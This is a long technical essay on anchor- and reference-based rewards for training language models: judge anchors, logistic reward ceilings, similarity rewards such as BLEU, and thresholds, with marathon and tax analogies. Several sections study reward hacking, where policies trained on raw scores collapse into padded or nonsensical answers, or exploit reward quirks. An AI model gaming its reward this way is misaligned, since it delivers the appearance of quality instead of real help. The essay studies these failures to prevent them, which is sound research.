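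Stronger anchors may become more useful as a policy improves. Reflection AI trained its model to be helpful by comparing the model's responses with anchor responses. The model's ratings in the company's own tests rose steadily after the team switched to stronger judges and anchors and fixed some ways of gaming the reward. But the team changed the judges and anchors together, so there is no way to tell how much the anchors contributed.

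### Why average models make good anchors in evaluation

Evaluation has a similar problem, and researchers have measured it on a much larger scale. Public benchmarks often rank models by comparing each one with a single anchor model, to avoid comparing every pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the ranking depends on the choice of anchor. Five model judges compared every pair of 22 models on each of 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

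This gave them a full ranking for each judge. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.818. The Gemma-based ranking put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the o3-based ranking put 21. Weak models also made poor anchors. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, had a correlation of 0.827.

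The choice of anchor also affected how well the rankings agreed with human preferences. The gap in rank correlation between the best and worst anchor was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judge, when each compared every pair, was 0.18. Developers usually put a lot of effort into choosing a judge, and these figures suggest that the anchor deserves about as much attention.

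Saturation explains much of the pattern. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative when o3 was the anchor, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest share for any anchor. Anchors with more informative prompts tended to produce more accurate rankings.

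This measure is closely related to the slope of the logistic reward. If two responses each have probability $p$ of beating the anchor, they get different win-or-lose verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the slope and can't exceed 50%. The measured shares could go higher because the judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones.

An anchor that yields fewer informative prompts requires a larger benchmark. An evaluator needs about 617 informative prompts to detect that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models differ. Getting that many takes about 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3. The benchmark has 750, so it can't reliably separate models this close with either anchor.

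The study didn't train any models, and its advice to choose a mediocre anchor doesn't directly apply to training. An average model is a good anchor for ranking 22 models because it is close in ability to many of them. In training, the responses being compared all come from one policy, so the most informative anchor is one that the policy currently beats about half the time. For a strong policy, that could be the best model available, and the right anchor gets stronger as the policy improves.

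### When a ceiling protects the policy

Saturation can also be useful, because a judge or reward model isn't equally reliable at every level of quality. If higher scores stop corresponding to better answers, a policy that is still optimized for them will get worse, which is called reward hacking. A reward that levels off above the anchor weakens the incentive to keep raising the score.

Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They designed their logistic reward, Preference As Reward, to meet both requirements. The anchor helps with the second. The policy starts as a copy of the model that writes the anchor responses, so its scores begin close to theirs, where the logistic curve is steepest.

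In the main experiment, described earlier, training on raw scores led to collapse, while training on the logistic reward did not. Asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, one policy trained on raw scores wrote at length about beaches and resorts but never gave the comparison. Another answered a request for slides about computer chips in aerospace with a string of impressive technical words that made no sense.

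Fu and colleagues also checked when the reward model became unreliable. Its predicted chance of beating the anchor matched a separate judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, and less well above that. The logistic reward doesn't cut off at that point. Its slope at 0.8 is 0.16, still 64% of the maximum, and it falls to 0.05 only when the predicted chance reaches 0.95, so the protection against unreliable scores increases gradually.

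Some of the protection doesn't require an anchor. When Fu and colleagues capped the raw reward, the policy's scores went down but its win rate went up. Strengthening the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. During a second pass through the data, though, the win rate with the logistic reward stayed fairly stable, while it declined with two of the best rival methods, one that rescaled rewards between the lowest and highest seen so far and one that averaged the weights of several reward models.

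The number of anchors hardly mattered. One anchor response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

### Setting the ceiling at the 85th percentile

The log-logistic reward of Wang and colleagues puts the ceiling in a different place. They argue that the anchor should represent a good response that the policy can realistically achieve, and should lie where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile as the anchor. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

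If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, this anchor lies 1.04 points above the starting model's average response. That response has a 26% chance of beating the anchor, and the slope of the reward is 0.74. After the policy improves by two points, its average response has a 72% chance of beating the anchor, and the slope is 0.28. The slope falls to 0.05 after an improvement of about four points. The policy can therefore improve well beyond the anchor before the signal becomes weak.

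An anchor that is too low makes the reward level off while the policy still has a lot to learn. An anchor that is too high leaves nearly every response on the steep, almost straight part of the curve. Training then works much as it would on raw scores, with no protection against reward hacking.

The anchor also controls the balance between several qualities. If the anchor for harmlessness is low, that reward saturates early and training concentrates on helpfulness. When Wang and colleagues trained for both qualities together, they lowered the helpfulness anchor to the 75th percentile. They could use a lower anchor because the two goals partly conflict, which makes either reward harder to saturate.

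The log-logistic reward did worse in the test by Fu and colleagues. Even without the length correction, the resulting policy won only 53.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and its responses were about 70% longer. One possible reason is that the log-logistic reward has no lower limit. A response ten points below the anchor gets a reward of about −10, whereas the logistic reward never goes below 0. Large negative rewards could make it harder for the critic to predict future rewards.

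The test may also have put the log-logistic reward at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues tried many KL penalty strengths and found that their reward needed a weaker penalty than raw scores did to move the policy equally far. Fu and colleagues used a standard KL penalty of 0.005 in their main experiments. Their result is reasonable evidence that the logistic version works better with those settings, but not in general.

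### A smaller benefit under GRPO

Protecting a policy from reward hacking mostly keeps it from getting worse, and does little to improve it at its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic reward has a limited effect on peak performance. Its main benefit is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

How much the logistic reward helps depends on the model. With PPO, the algorithm in the main experiment, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on raw scores eventually fell to a win rate of zero, while the same model trained on the logistic reward remained stable. A Qwen model trained on raw scores never collapsed, so the logistic reward had little to prevent. To check the automated judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses themselves. One preferred the policy trained on the logistic reward in 70% of cases and the other in 71.5%,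 close to the judge's 68.5%.

With GRPO, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Even for the Llama model, which did better with the logistic reward, that reward only made the decline milder. GRPO's lack of a critic is one likely reason the benefit was smaller.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards could be another reason. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points more than the anchor. Their logistic rewards are all between 0.982 and 0.999, so they barely differ. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the differences large again.

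| Lead over the anchor | Logistic reward | GRPO advantage with logistic reward | GRPO advantage with raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −1.64 | −1.34 |
| 5 | 0.993 | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 0.998 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| 7 | 0.999 | +0.91 | +1.34 |

The logistic reward still shrinks the gaps between the best responses, but the policy gets a large update even though every response is far above the anchor. This is a deduction from the formulas, and no experiment has isolated it. If it is right, dividing by the standard deviation restores much of the signal the logistic curve removes, including any errors the reward model makes at high scores. It can't do the same for win-or-lose rewards when all eight responses win, because their rewards are identical.

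## Rewards for resembling the anchor

A policy that wins nearly every comparison with its anchor gets little extra reward for improving further. If the reward measures how closely a response resembles the anchor, further improvement can lower the policy's reward.

### Better than the anchor, or closer to it?

A simple way to tell the two kinds of reward apart is to submit an exact copy of the anchor. If the judge decides which text is better, the copy ties and a better answer earns more. If the judge measures similarity, the copy gets the highest possible score. Writing $s(y,a)$ for the similarity between a response $y$ and an anchor $a$,

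$$s(y,a) \le s(a,a)$$

Changing the copy can therefore never raise the score, even if the change is an improvement. In the earlier dented car example, the human summary would score 12/12 for reused words and summary A only 5/12, although the reward model scored A 2.5 points higher.

The difference between resemblance and quality matters less while the policy is much worse than the anchor, because making a bad answer more like a good one usually improves it. Once the remaining differences are improvements on the anchor or matters of taste, more resemblance no longer makes the answer better. We should therefore expect resemblance rewards to help weak policies with good anchors and to harm strong policies with poor ones.

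### Why several references favour the typical answer

Using many references doesn't remove the problem. If references are drawn with probabilities $p(a)$, a response earns on average

$$R(y) = \sum_a p(a)\,s(y,a)$$

Suppose 40% of people open a story with the weather, 35% with dialogue and 25% with a death, and the reward is 1 for matching a randomly drawn reference. A policy that always opens with the weather gets an average reward of 0.40, while one that chooses openings in the same proportions as people do gets 0.345. Supervised training on the same stories instead maximises the average log-probability of the references, so the best policy reproduces the 40/35/25 split.

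Partial credit can favour an answer even blander than any of the references. Suppose three references each make eight points, six shared by all three and two unique to each. An answer's overlap with a reference is scored as twice the number of points they share, divided by the total number of points in both.

| Answer | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Only the six common points | 0.86 |
| A copy of one reference | 0.83 |
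| All twelve points | 0.80 |

The answer without any of the distinctive points gets the highest reward. Counting a phrase as a match if it appears in any of the references, as the word-overlap measure BLEU does, avoids this. The answer with all twelve points would then lose no reward for its breadth.

### What a label does to listeners

Human raters can also start judging resemblance instead of quality. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. They tested three speech synthesisers with MUSHRA, the listening test described earlier, using a human recording as both the labelled reference and the hidden copy.

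Varadhan and colleagues also ran blind comparisons, in which 15 listeners per language compared synthetic speech with the recording on a scale from −3 to +3. In Tamil, listeners preferred the best synthesiser, StyleTTS2, to the recording by 0.24 points. But in the MUSHRA test, StyleTTS2 scored 71 and the recording 85. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to reference-matching bias.

To test this, they had separate groups of about 100 listeners per language rate the same speech without the label.

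| Speech | Recording labelled | No label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, best synthesiser | 71.4 | 76.6 | +5.3 |
| Tamil, human recording | 85.2 | 78.7 | −6.5 |
| Hindi, best synthesiser | 67.7 | 68.8 | +1.1 |
| Hindi, human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | −7.8 |

The gap shrank from 13.8 points to 2.1 in Tamil and roughly halved in Hindi. But more than half of the Tamil change and nearly all of the Hindi change came from a lower score for the recording. The label seems to have inflated the score of the hidden copy, which listeners could recognise as a match. The evidence that it also lowered the scores of good synthetic speech is strong only in Tamil.

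A label on the reference matters most for training when it changes how raters rank the policy's own responses. Removing the label left the three Tamil synthesisers in the same order but widened the best one's lead over the second from 5.7 points to 8.1. Labelling the reference may therefore lead raters to understate how much better the best responses are.

Varadhan and colleagues also point to a muffled copy of the Hindi recording, which outscored all three synthesisers. They think listeners rewarded it for matching the reference's rhythm and intonation. That is doubtful, because it scored about the same without the label (71.8) as with it (70.8).

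A standard quality check can make the bias worse. Under MUSHRA rules, listeners are excluded if they rate the hidden copy of the reference recording below 90 in more than 15% of cases. If some of the synthetic speech really is better than the recording, this removes some of the listeners who noticed. Under stricter versions of the rule, the synthesisers' scores fell and the recording's rose.

### Reference bias in translation

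Translation contests have for years given human raters a reference translation so that people who don't speak the original language can judge the entries. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, cites Fomicheva and Specia (2016) and Bentivogli and colleagues (2018) as finding reference bias among raters. He counts a third study, by Ma and colleagues (2017), as evidence against such bias, although a later paper describes that study as finding more bias when references were poor.

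Toral re-examined a 2019 contest in which a machine translation from German to English had tied with a human one. The raters had judged both against a second human translation. The machine's output was much closer to this reference (BLEU 35.9) than the human translation was (BLEU 21.9). Toral then asked two professional translators to compare the texts with the German original. Both preferred the human translation, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%.

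The human translator may therefore have lost points for choosing different words from the reference. But a third evaluator, who was not a translator, preferred the machine's output by 66% to 19% even without a labelled reference. Many of the contest's raters weren't translators either, so their lack of expertise could also explain the tie.

Automatic similarity scores favour the reference's style by design. Human translators often follow the sentence structure of the source text, a style linguists call translationese, so these scores favour systems that do the same. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase reference translations as much as possible. When they used BLEU to rank 22 English-to-German systems, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.88 with the original references to 0.91 with the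 paraphrases. The paraphrases were the better anchor even though raters had judged them slightly less accurate than the originals, with scores of 81.8 and 85.3 out of 100.

References may also no longer be better than the translations they are used to score. Kim, Park and Kim (*REBEAL*, 2026) looked at annual contests in which annotators marked errors in both human references and machine translations. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. One of the 2024 pairs had two references, and the four references that year placed second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Depending on the year and language pair, 19% to 87% of reference segments contained at least one error.

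A policy rewarded for resembling flawed references could learn to repeat their errors. Better similarity measures don't fully solve this problem. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in references with wrong ones, two of the strongest learned measures scored the same translation higher against the corrupted reference than against the original in 23% and 27% of segments.

The choice of reference matters even when the answers seem clear-cut. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a test of finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer messages in six languages. They scored two annotators' labels against the test's official reference, then scored the same labels against a reference made independently by experts. The first annotator's score fell from 91.6 to 86.7, while the second's fell only from 88.8 to 86.8, so the first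 annotator no longer led.

When the two annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the system almost always kept the first annotator's version, so the official reference was partly a copy of that annotator's labels. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to conventions, such as whether a title is part of a name. A policy trained to match this reference would earn part of its reward by learning the first annotator's habits.

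### Training on shared words

BLEU measures how many of a response's phrases of one to four words also appear in the reference, and penalises responses shorter than the reference. *BLEUBERI* used BLEU as the only reward in GRPO training on 5,000 prompts. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training on a reward model and 35.3 for random rewards. On creative tasks, the policy trained on BLEU scored 66.7 and the one trained on the reward model scored 67.2, so resembling a single reference did no obvious harm there.

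The Qwen model had not been through its developer's instruction training, so it had a lot to gain from imitating decent answers. A smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts supports this explanation. Training on prompts where the model's answers least resembled the references gave an average of 45.3, while training on prompts where the resemblance was already strongest gave 33.4, slightly below the starting point. However, the two sets of prompts may have differed in other ways.

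The source of the references mattered more than the choice between BLEU and a reward model. Training runs that differed only in their references averaged 45.3 with the dataset's own references, 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro. People had written about half of the dataset's own references. Gemini ranked highest of the models on a public leaderboard, so the low average with its references was not due to Gemini being a weak model.

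Length may have put Gemini's references at a disadvantage. They averaged 670 tokens (word fragments), but training cut the policy's responses off at 512, so the policy could not match a typical Gemini reference, however good its answer was. The dataset's own references may also have had an advantage, because the researchers had used them to select the prompts.

*BLEUBERI* also found a stylistic habit that the policy had not copied from its anchors. After BLEU training, the Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. The policy trained on a reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". The researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency the model had picked up before this training. One extra word hardly changes the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward did little to discourage the habit.

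### Learning to rate an answer against a reference

Word overlap did worse in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* by Li, Chang and colleagues (2025). Their starting models could already follow instructions, and their references came from Reddit answers, web documents and an older OpenAI model. They compared two similarity measures, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, with a learned scorer called PrefBERT and a reward model that uses no reference. ROUGE-L rewards the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words.

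PrefBERT was trained on 19,000 examples, each containing an answer, a reference, and a rating from 1 to 5 of the answer's quality against the reference. Because the ratings measure quality, not just similarity, an answer can score well even if its wording is quite different from the reference's. But PrefBERT's input doesn't include the prompt, so it can't distinguish a useful point from an irrelevant one if neither is in the reference.

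The table shows the results for a three-billion-parameter model. The human raters were four of the researchers, who did not know which model had written each response.

| Reward | Words per response | Responses with formatting | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 194 | 29% | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 22% | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 24% | 3.49 | 3.23 |
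| PrefBERT | 258 | 81% | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model without a reference | 710 | 67% | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 rated the policy lower after training with either similarity reward. Its ratings of a smaller policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell much more, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. Human ratings of the larger policy hardly changed. The references were probably worse than what the larger policy could already write, since supervised training on them lowered GPT-4's rating to 2.59. This fits the expectation that rewarding resemblance to poor references harms a strong policy.

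PrefBERT did best with the human raters. Its advantage may be larger than it appears in the table, because the reported overall rating of 3.36 can't be right when its ratings on the three datasets are all higher (3.5 to 3.6).

The policy trained on PrefBERT also used much more formatting, such as headings and bold text. References from Reddit and web pages probably contain little of this, so the formatting more likely came from the ratings used to train PrefBERT than from the anchors.

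### The likelihood of a reference answer

Some methods have the policy write out its reasoning, then set the reward to the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer given that reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced one such method, VeriFree, which uses the likelihood of the whole answer both to reward the reasoning and to weight supervised training on the answer.

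RLPR, a similar method from the same year, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the likelihood is 0.08 but the average is 0.63. One unexpected word in the reference therefore lowers the reward less under RLPR.

Neither method scores the policy's own final answer. Suppose the question is what causes tides, and the reference answer is "the Moon's gravity". Reasoning that also covers the Sun's smaller effect could lead to a better answer but make those exact words less likely, which would lower the reward.

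If people give several acceptable answers and the dataset contains one of them at random, the likelihood reward favours a model that puts all its probability on the most common answer, as with the story openings. Rewarding the logarithm of the likelihood would instead favour a model that gives each answer as often as people do.

The VeriFree paper reports that the method matched and often beat methods that use a separate model to check answers. But in *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that VeriFree averaged 45.5 on six reasoning benchmarks, below both RLPR at 50.0 and a method with a separate checking model at 48.3. All three started from a Qwen model that scored 37.7. VeriFree and RLPR also raised that model's score on a writing benchmark from 38.3 to 69.5 and 67.5 respectively, although the developer's instruction-trained version scored 80.7.

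Huang and colleagues argue that RLPR ties the policy too closely to the reference's wording. Their method adds a bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference answer. It raised the writing score from 67.5 to 70.9 with Qwen and from 53.5 to 71.6 with Llama.

The paper's writing score for the original Llama model, 66.3, and the four scores before it may be copying errors, because they are identical to those of another model in the same table. If the writing score is correct, RLPR made the model's writing much worse.

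The size of the improvement is also puzzling. At the default settings, the bonus is at most about a thousandth of the main reward, so it should matter only when the responses in a group have nearly equal rewards. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

The researchers tested sensitivity to wording by having another model rephrase the reference answers and measuring the probability each policy assigned to the new versions. Their policy gave the rephrased answers higher probabilities than the RLPR policy did, but it also gave higher probabilities to the original answers, so the test isn't clear evidence that RLPR had overfitted to the original wording.

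### Resembling a body of good writing

The target can also be a model trained on many references. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, fine-tuned a model on high-quality writing and rewarded the policy for text to which this specialist model assigned high probability. They proved that, without a penalty, the best policy always outputs the specialist's most probable next token. They called the resulting preference for safe, common phrasing triviality bias.

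A KL penalty only softens this. Suppose the specialist is also the reference model, and it opens stories with the weather 40% of the time, with dialogue 35%, and with a death 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy opens with the weather 81% of the time, with dialogue 19%, and with a death less than 1%.

To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for tokens that became more probable when the model learned from good writing:

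$$\log \pi_s + k(1-\pi_s)^\lambda \log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the token's probability under the specialist, $\pi_b$ is its probability under the same model before fine-tuning, and $k$ and $\lambda$ control the size of the bonus. With $k = \lambda = 1$, a stock word with a probability of 90% under both models has a reward of −0.11 with or without the correction. A word that fine-tuning made more probable, from 5% to 20%, has a reward of −1.61 without the correction and −0.50 with it. The stock word still has the higher reward, but the gap shrinks from 1.50 to 0.39.

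If both models stay fixed, the best policy without a penalty still picks a single token each time (ties aside), as it would with any fixed reward, so the correction can only change which token it picks.

Even training on the uncorrected reward improved scores. On a long-form writing benchmark, a Qwen model scored 83.1 after fine-tuning, 84.5 after further training on the uncorrected reward, and 86.3 with the correction. On literature and arts tasks, the scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8. Training presumably stopped well before the policy reached the bland optimum. Model judges gave all these scores, so they don't show whether human readers would notice the difference.

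The researchers measured diversity by how evenly the policy spread its probability over possible next tokens. Diversity fell during training with and without the correction, but more slowly with it. The researchers also had three models pick out excellent sentences. The corrected reward ranked 36% of these sentences among the highest in their text, compared with 21% for the uncorrected reward.

### Keeping the facts without the wording

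The main argument for resemblance rewards is that references contain facts a judge may lack. Suppose someone asks for the world's population in 2000. A reward model might give a high score to a fluent answer with the wrong number, but that answer won't match the phrase "6.1 billion" in the reference.

*BLEUBERI* found some evidence of this benefit. On three sets of factual questions, the share of claims supported by web searches was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for the policy trained on BLEU than for the policy trained on a reward model. On one set, the BLEU policy's answers were about half as long, so it may have made fewer errors partly because it made fewer claims.

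References can also discourage padding. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the policy trained without a reference wrote almost three times as many words as the one trained on PrefBERT, and human raters disliked its output. But in *BLEUBERI*, both Qwen models wrote longer answers after training on BLEU than after training on a reward model, though the Llama model wrote shorter ones.

A developer could keep most of the factual benefit by checking the content against the reference and judging the wording separately. In the dented-car example, the three checks could be whether the summary mentions the damage, says the flatmate denies causing it, and asks about the repair money. Summary A passes all three, while B, C and D each pass two. D, which scored highest on reused words, no longer gains from copying the anchor's phrasing.

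The anchor isn't enough to check everything, because a good answer may contain facts that the anchor leaves out. Summary A mentions a £400 dent, and only the original post can confirm the amount. The post would also show that D's question about making the flatmate move out is invented. A judge could then compare the writing without knowing which text is the reference. The speech experiment suggests that this would reduce the bias towards answers that match the reference.

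Content is easiest to separate from wording in short factual answers, where a checker can accept "6.1 billion" and "6,100,000,000" as the same number, and hardest in writing such as poems and jokes, where the wording is part of the content.

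## Abrupt changes in reward at the anchor

Even when a judge checks facts against the anchor and rates the writing separately, the developer still has to turn its verdict into a numerical reward. If that reward changes abruptly at the anchor's level, the policy may do best by producing outputs only slightly better than the anchor.

### Jumps, kinks and slopes

A reward jumps at the anchor if a tiny improvement there raises it by a large amount. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss does this, and *Writing-RL* splits the jump into two smaller ones by giving 0.5 for a tie. At a kink, the reward is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, for example because falling short of the anchor lowers the reward more than beating it by the same margin raises it. On a smooth slope, a small improvement raises the reward by about the same amount just below the anchor as just above it.

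Suppose a response can have any quality $q$ from 0 to 8, the anchor has quality 4, and each unit of quality subtracts 0.05 from the policy's net reward. This deduction could come from a KL penalty, a length penalty, or other prompts whose answers get worse as this one improves. The table compares three rewards after the deduction. The jump gives 1 for passing 4. The kink gives 0.09 per unit up to 4 and 0.04 per unit after that. The smooth slope gives $q/8$.

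| Reward | Net reward just above 4 | Net reward at 8 | Best quality | Costs per unit at which the policy stops at the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.80 | 0.60 | Just above 4 | Anything up to 0.25 |
| Kink | 0.16 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Smooth slope | 0.30 | 0.60 | 8 | None |

Under the jump, raising quality beyond 4 adds no reward but still increases the penalty. The kink stops the policy only if the penalty per unit of quality lies between the two slopes. If the penalty were 0.03 per unit, the policy would continue to 8 under the kink but would still stop just above 4 under the jump.

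Allowing ties moves the stopping point. If the judge declares a tie whenever the two responses are within half a unit of each other in quality, the reward rises to 0.5 at a quality of 3.5 and to 1 at 4.5. Net reward is then highest, at 0.78, when quality is just above 4.5.

### Why noise weakens the jump

Real judges make mistakes, so a response slightly better than the anchor sometimes loses. Suppose the chance of passing is $\sigma((q-4)/s)$, where a larger $s$ means a noisier judge. With $s = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

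| Noise $s$ | Steepest slope of the reward | Best quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Just above 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0 |

With a noisy judge, a response of quality 4.1 passes only slightly more than half the time, so the policy benefits from exceeding the anchor by a wider margin. At $s = 2$, reward rises gradually around the anchor instead of jumping, and the policy does best at a quality of 8. But too much noise removes the incentive altogether. At $s = 6$, an extra unit of quality always lowers net reward.

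Differences in anchor quality also smooth the jump in reward, much as an inconsistent judge does. If anchor quality varies between prompts and the policy can't tell which prompts have strong anchors, its expected reward is an average over many jumps at different levels of quality. The incentive to stop improving once past the anchor would therefore be sharpest with a very consistent judge and anchors of very similar quality.

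### Finishing just under four hours

People bunch at thresholds, even ones that carry no prize. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) studied 9.5 million marathon finishing times and found that 51.4% more runners finished in the last minute before three hours than in the minute after. The difference was 21.7% at three and a half hours and 29.6% at four hours. About 47,000 more runners finished in the four minutes before the four-hour mark than a smooth curve fitted to the surrounding times would predict.

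Some of the bunching came from pacing, since a milder form was already visible at ten kilometres, and some came from effort near the end. Most runners slow down over the last 2.2 kilometres. Those on course to finish close to four hours slowed by 6–8%, while those on course to finish five to fifteen minutes either side of it slowed by 8–11%. About a quarter of all runners sped up at the end, compared with roughly 35% of those right on target for a round-number time.

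Allen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Finish times bunched most strongly at three hours, even though that has not been a qualifying time for the Boston Marathon since 1989. Bunching also appeared in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which had no official pacesetters. The data don't show whether the value runners place on their finish time has a jump or a kink at a round number, because either can produce the bunching if each further minute gained beyond the goal also matters less.

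The likely reason is that runners treat the round number as a goal. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that a goal divides results into gains and losses, and that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In one of their examples, which Collins repeats in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish both stop after 35 sit-ups, but Sally is pleased because her goal was 31, while Trish is disappointed because hers was 39. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points* lists a successful replication by Au and Feldman (2024), who found strong support for the prediction that people are more willing to make an effort when a goal is close.

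It is less clear whether people use their own past performance as a reference point, the way a developer uses an earlier version of the policy as the anchor. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal Bests as Reference Points*, found that people try harder when they are just short of a personal best and are less motivated after setting a new one. But Allen and colleagues found that marathon runners' finishing times bunch very little at their previous times in the same race.

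### Thresholds that cost money

Tax records allow a direct comparison of jumps and kinks. In Pakistan, earning slightly more than certain cutoffs raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, so the total tax bill jumped. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found large, sharp bunching just below these cutoffs and too few people just above them. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule that changed only the rate on additional income, in effect replacing each jump with kinks. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. A little bunching sometimes appeared at the new kinks where it was expected, but it was not statistically significant.

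Most people didn't respond even to the jumps. Just above each cutoff is a range of incomes where people could work less and keep more money, but about 90% of the wage earners in that range, and 50–80% of the self-employed, didn't do so. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without the frictions that kept people from responding, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed.

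People can also misread a threshold. According to *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, South African taxpayers appear to treat the kink where income tax begins as a jump.

Such incentives can be costly in pay schemes. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software company whose commission rates rose as staff sold more. Salespeople timed deals to increase their commissions and offered much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal benefited them. The lower prices cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

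A threshold can also discourage people who are far below it. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2011) describes a study by Misra and Nair of sales agents at a contact lens manufacturer. Agents who had no chance of making their quota had a reason to postpone effort until the next period, and the researchers estimated from their model that removing quotas would raise profit. A policy that always loses to its anchor is in a similar position, though it can't defer effort to a later period.

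### From runners to policies

Only the arithmetic of the analogy carries over. When reward jumps at the anchor and improving has a downside, whether sore legs or a KL penalty, it is best to stop just past the jump. Without a downside, the reward favors neither stopping there nor going further, so the policy's quality above the anchor would depend on chance and on what it learns from other prompts.

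Unlike a runner, who can look at a watch and speed up, a policy usually writes its response without seeing the anchor or the judge's verdict, so it can't ease off within an answer once it is ahead. Any bunching has to develop over many updates. Runners also change their goals during a race. Allen and colleagues found slight bunching before four hours even among runners whose pace at halfway would have had them finish at least 15 minutes earlier. A policy's threshold, by contrast, stays fixed unless the developer's method changes it.

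Human feelings about success and failure don't carry over to reward-trained models either. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* reports that reaching one goal and missing another feels worse than the sum of the two separate feelings. A policy trained on the sum of two rewards receives that sum, and it is loss-averse only if the developer builds loss aversion into the reward.

With a KL penalty, bunching can appear for a reason that doesn't apply to runners. The best policy multiplies the probability of every winning response by the same amount, so winning responses keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference model. Suppose the quality of the reference model's responses is roughly normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the anchor has quality 4. Few winning responses then beat the anchor by much. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a noiseless judge, the best policy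 almost always beats the anchor, and 86% of its responses have quality between 4 and 5.

| Reward | Average quality, $\beta = 0.1$ | Average quality, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| $q/8$ | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The reward with a jump produces the better policy under the stricter penalty, because it removes nearly all the responses below 4. Relaxing the penalty has no further effect with this reward, but raises the average by more than a point with the smooth reward.

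All of this is deduction, and bunching has so far been measured only in people. *Elo-Evolve*'s limit of 300 extra words would allow a fairly simple test. If trained policies behave like taxpayers, many responses should exceed the opponent's length by just under 300 words, and few by just over 300.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

One training method takes its reward curve directly from research on how people value gains and losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, a typical person values a gain of $x$ at $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ at $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$. A gain of 10 is worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1, and the curve has a kink at the reference point.

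Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this idea to language models as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It learns from stored responses, each with a label of desirable or undesirable. By contrast, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, needs pairs in which someone has picked the better response. In KTO, the quantity that counts as a gain or a loss is how much more probable training has made the response:

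$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

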